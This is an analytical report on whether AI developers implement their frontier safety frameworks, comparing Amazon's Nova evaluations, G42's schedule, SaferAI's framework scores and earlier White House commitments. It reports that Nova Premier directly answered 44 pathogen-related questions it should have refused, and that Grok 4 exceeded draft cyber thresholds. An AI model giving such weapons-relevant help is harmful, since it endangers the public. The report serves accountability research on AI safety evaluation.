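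A company has adopted its framework if the framework affects what it does with real models. Someone has to run the tests and compare the results with the thresholds, and a bad result has to be able to change or stop a release. Most of this happens out of sight, but it should leave some public signs:

| Sign | Why it suggests adoption | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Tests cost money, and the results may be embarrassing | The company may choose easy tests |
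| A named threshold applied to a real model | It connects a result to a promise | The company interprets its own threshold |
| A delayed release | Delays are expensive | A harmless model gives no reason for one |
| A completed outside audit | Someone else has looked | The auditor may see only what the company provides |
| A revision made after use | Experience has exposed a problem | The company may be loosening a rule or following a new law |

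A governance board isn't on the list, because a company can announce one at almost no cost. The public record for the four companies looks like this:

| Sign | G42 | Naver | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | A public leaderboard, but no results against its own thresholds | None known | Counts of reviews | Two reports |
| Threshold applied to a model | None known | Has no thresholds | Unclear | Three thresholds, two models |
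| Delayed release | None known | None known | None known | None known, but added safeguards |
| Outside audit | Promised every year, none known | None known | None known | Outside reviews of two of the three risk areas |
| Revision after use | None known | Revised for other stated reasons | Revised, citing laws and standards | Working on its thresholds |

### Amazon's two evaluations

Amazon has the best record of the four. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) contains the first published results under Amazon's framework, for what was then the company's most capable model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) followed six months later with the second set. Both teams worked at Amazon, and each concluded that the model it tested was below all three thresholds.

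| | Nova Premier, July 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The firm Nemesys Insights asked 120 questions, and three experts scored each answer | Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants |
| Cyberattacks | Amazon's own security teams | Tests in simulated company networks, with no outside reviewer named |
| Automated AI research | METR read transcripts of six tasks and logs of simulations | METR read transcripts and benchmark scores, and got extra information about the testing |

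In the second evaluation, Nemesys found that Nova 2.0 Lite meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. The model was still below the overall CBRN threshold, so Amazon's framework didn't strictly require new safeguards, but Amazon added filters and monitoring for radiological topics anyway. Amazon was responding to a test result, which it wouldn't have had if it had only filled in a template.

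The Nova Premier results are more worrying. The 120 questions covered synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering pathogens. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

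Amazon still judged the model safe to release, which was consistent with its framework. A model meets the threshold only if it enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and accurate answers alone don't achieve that. But Google had designed early warnings for this kind of result, and Amazon left that part of Google's system out of its own framework.

Amazon's framework calls for testing the most a model can do, but some of the tests of Nova Premier also measured its safeguards. In one hacking challenge, content filters blocked the model before it could finish its attack. METR noted that filters were also active in the research simulations and recommended repeating some of those with the safeguards off.

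Amazon seems to have improved on this by the second round. It gave METR information to help rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model. It also told METR the longest possible gap between the model's internal use and its public release, which partly makes up for the framework's lack of a rule on internal use.

Outsiders still can't determine for themselves whether a model crosses a threshold, because the thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. On a test of troubleshooting difficult virology experiments, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, while expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. That score doesn't prove that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, but Krishna and colleagues don't say what score would have counted against release.

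They also write that the external reviewers agreed the model was "safe for public release". That claim is broader than what the reviewers examined. METR's statement covers only automated AI research, and Nemesys studied only CBRN weapons.

AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) gives 2 December 2025 as the model's publication date, about a month before the safety results appeared. Amazon may well have finished the tests before the release, as its framework requires, but its report doesn't give the dates of the tests.

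Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is supposed to be a "living document", but METR's index showed no update to it by December 2025. Amazon has since described work with outside experts on "updated Critical Capability Thresholds" in its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), Amazon is cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model. That model is more likely to reach a threshold, which would test whether Amazon follows the framework.

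### G42's schedule

G42's record is easier to check because its commitments had deadlines. It published its framework in February 2025, with a first phase of work due within six months and a second within a year.

| Promise | Due | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Governance board | At once | Four members named in February 2025; a committee with another name by October |
| Phase 1: governance structures, basic security, definitions of capabilities | August 2025 | Committees and policies described |
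| Phase 2: wider safeguards, red-teaming, monitoring | February 2026 | Described in general terms, without results for the two thresholds |
| External review every year | February 2026 | Still in the future tense in October 2025 |
| Transparency report every year | February 2026 | Published in October 2025 |
| Phase 3: continuous improvement | After February 2026 | No end point to check |

Publishing a transparency report is the one promise G42 clearly kept. The report shows that the company did more than publish a framework. It describes a register of all the models G42 is developing, a checklist of more than forty questions for AI suppliers, and basic training that 92% of full-time employees had completed. One of G42's committees can halt a project in extreme cases.

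It doesn't contain a result for any G42 model against the biological or cyber threshold. The February announcement had promised a report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". The benchmarks G42 presents in most detail measure the quality of Arabic text and the performance of medical models. These are useful but have little to do with the catastrophic risks in the framework. The same was true of the work Naver described in 2024.

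On the day it announced the framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. But a ranking doesn't show which score would put a model over a threshold. G42's models may be so far below the thresholds that a comparison with another company's harmless model is enough to show this. If so, G42 could have reported that in one sentence for each model, naming the test and the model used for comparison.

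The governance board is harder to trace. By October it had apparently become the "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee", though its name varies slightly within the report. G42 may have merged two bodies. G42 doesn't say how many cases the committee had reviewed or whether it had rejected any. The highest body, an executive council, had written its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet started work eight months after the framework came out.

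The same report also replaces the three phases with a two-year roadmap of 23 initiatives, many of them underway and the rest scheduled. Readers therefore cannot tell whether G42 finished the first phase on time.

In February 2026, when the first external review was due, G42's *Publications* page listed the framework and one transparency report but no audit. G42 had not promised to publish the review, so it may have taken place privately. That month G42 also signed an agreement with Credo AI, an AI governance company. Andrew Jackson is now G42's group chief AI officer (The National, 2026). If he still leads the board, he is responsible both for restraining G42's models and for AI across the group.

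### Naver's assessments and Microsoft's reviews

A frontier system at Naver should have had eight quarterly assessments between the company's two frameworks, but there is no public record of any. Naver may have done them privately, since it never promised to publish the results. It may also have decided that none of its models counted as frontier AI, in which case no assessments were due.

Naver's 2026 revision is weak evidence that the assessments didn't matter much. A company that had tested for loss of control every quarter for two years would probably have learned something, even if only that the tests weren't useful. Naver mentioned no such findings among its reasons for the new framework.

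Microsoft publishes more numbers. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. This is good evidence of a working review process, but not that the frontier framework is working, because most products and features don't involve a new frontier model and the counts don't show how many reviews changed a decision.

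Microsoft has also described its deployment rule to the OECD, but that doesn't show that it has applied the rule. To check, a reader would need to see the grade that a particular model received and the tests behind it. Microsoft could now apply the rule to its own models, including the one described in its *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, as well as to models it gets from partners.

Microsoft's revised framework is a better document than the first because it describes more of the reasoning behind the tests. Microsoft writes that it models how each danger it tracks could lead to harm, with advice from outside experts, and uses this to decide which attackers and scenarios to test. But Microsoft attributed the revision as a whole to new laws and industry standards, so the revision isn't evidence that anyone had used the first version and found it lacking.

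### Signatories without a framework

Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025, according to METR. Three were Chinese. These are the other five:

| Company | Country | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | No framework |
| Inflection AI | United States | No framework |
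| IBM | United States | A summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices |

Stelling and colleagues, whose text mentions events of February 2026, also list the first three as missing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last among the companies it assessed on safety in general and gave it a failing grade, even though the European Union, where Mistral is based, is a leader in regulating AI safety. xAI also failed, although it had published a framework.

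The United Arab Emirates and South Korea each had two signatories, and in both countries one published a framework for severe risks and the other didn't, so nationality doesn't explain much. The effort of writing one isn't a convincing explanation either, given METR's templates and its offer of help.

If publishing a framework were an empty gesture with no downside, nearly every signatory would have done it. Eight didn't, which suggests either that companies saw some downside, such as attracting criticism, or that they expected no penalty for staying silent. A published framework is therefore only slightly more than an empty signal.

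### What the frameworks commit companies to

Even a company that follows its framework perfectly may not be doing much if the framework asks for little. SaferAI's study measures this. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave equal weight to four areas:

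- **Identification:** how the company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm.
- **Analysis:** how much risk it will accept, and how it measures this.
- **Treatment:** what safeguards it will use, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who decides, who checks the decision, and what the public learns.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
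|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
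| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, borrowed from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The finding about vague language is more troubling. Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several also judge their own risk by comparison with competitors. Even with the framework and a model's test results, a reader often couldn't predict what the company would do next.

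Meyer and Rowan would have expected vague language from companies that keep policy and practice apart. But companies that are honestly uncertain also write vaguely, since nobody knows which safeguards will suit a model that doesn't exist yet. Vagueness therefore can't show that a company is insincere, but it makes insincerity very hard to detect.

xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained those thresholds. xAI may have had good reasons for changing them, but the original thresholds did not keep it from releasing Grok 4. It also released the model without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results.

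### Do closer copies score higher?

The three early companies average 29%, and the nine later signatories average 16%. Among the later signatories, the four that had borrowed numbers, names, wording or design by then (G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Naver) average 17.5%, and four that had borrowed little (Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and xAI, before its 2026 rewrite) average about 15%. Magic is hard to place in either group. The difference between the two groups is small, so the early companies' higher average doesn't mean that copying would have raised the others' scores.

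A gap of two points between groups of four is too small to be meaningful. It also disappears without G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, because the remaining three borrowers average about 15%, as the other group does.

The results differ by area, though the groups are still very small. The borrowers score higher on treatment, averaging 21% against 13%, and on governance, at 26% against 15%, but lower on identification, at 11% against 17%. Safeguards are easier to copy from another company's document than an account of how a company's own models could cause a disaster. Meta and xAI, which started from their own threat scenarios or benchmarks, scored highest on that kind of analysis. The borrowers seem to have adopted the early companies' conclusions without repeating the reasoning.

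The amount of copied text also does not predict the score. Microsoft reused the most wording and got 18%, while G42 reused almost none and got 24%. Google, the likely source of the G42 framework's design, got 20%.

SaferAI disclosed its part in G42's framework, but the result still calls for some caution. The criteria come from a paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. Advisers will recommend what they think a framework should contain and later give credit for it, even if they grade fairly. G42's governance score of 38%, the second highest of the twelve, measures what the company promised. No public record has appeared for some of those promises, including the external reviews.

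Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company would score badly if it kept careful practices secret, and well if it published detailed promises and ignored them. Their table should therefore be read alongside the record of what companies did, where Amazon, which scored an ordinary 18%, has shown more evidence of implementation than G42.

### An earlier set of promises

The companies' record on older promises gives a rough idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies' average score was 53%.

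Ten of the sixteen also signed the Seoul commitments, and they did somewhat better, with an average of 63%:

| Company | White House score | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | Something else |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes |
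| Inflection AI | 37% | No |

The six companies with the highest scores, which are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, all published frameworks, and the company with the lowest score didn't. The White House record might therefore have helped to predict who would publish after Seoul, although ten companies are too few to be confident. It provides no direct evidence about Naver or G42, which weren't part of the earlier agreement.

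A score of 53% is an imperfect measure of how many promises companies kept. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so some zeros must belong to companies that acted without publishing enough evidence of it. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but in many cases this was because they didn't make models that produce either.

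The scores for individual commitments are more informative than the overall average. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. For the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% is consistent with its company scores.) Secrecy is easier to justify for security than for other commitments, but three companies satisfied two of the three security questions without disclosing much.

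The Seoul record is similar so far. Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) published a framework, which was the most visible thing they had promised. Eleven of those frameworks discuss weight security, but if companies act as they did after the White House commitments, far fewer will ever show what they have done to secure their weights.

### The case for copying

SaferAI's scores are still a strong argument for more copying. A company that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18% and well above Anthropic's 34%.

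Copying also saves effort that a company can spend on testing. A small developer gains little by writing its own definition of a dangerous biological capability, and it risks a serious mistake. Shared definitions also make results easier to compare. If every company used the same threshold and the same tests, an outsider could notice when one of them judged the same score more leniently. Outsiders can't do this at present, because even frameworks with similar wording let each company choose its own tests.

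The claim that copying spreads tested practice is the weaker part of the argument. Nobody had much experience with the early policies when the later signatories were writing, so in 2024 they were copying reasonable guesses by respected companies. Google itself later dropped both its deployment levels and its sixfold interval.

Still, a company can borrow a text first and put it into practice later. Amazon gave its thresholds a name very close to Google's but adopted few of the parts around them. Within a year, it had used the thresholds to judge two models, let outsiders criticise the tests and added safeguards after an uncomfortable finding. The named thresholds gave METR and Nemesys something definite to check. G42 may be on the same path more slowly. It now has staff whose job is to carry out its policies, and such staff can make the policies harder for a company to ignore.

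Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If such a company copied a sentence to meet a summit deadline, it could now be fined for not doing what the sentence describes. The fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken its commitments by replacing "will" with "may".
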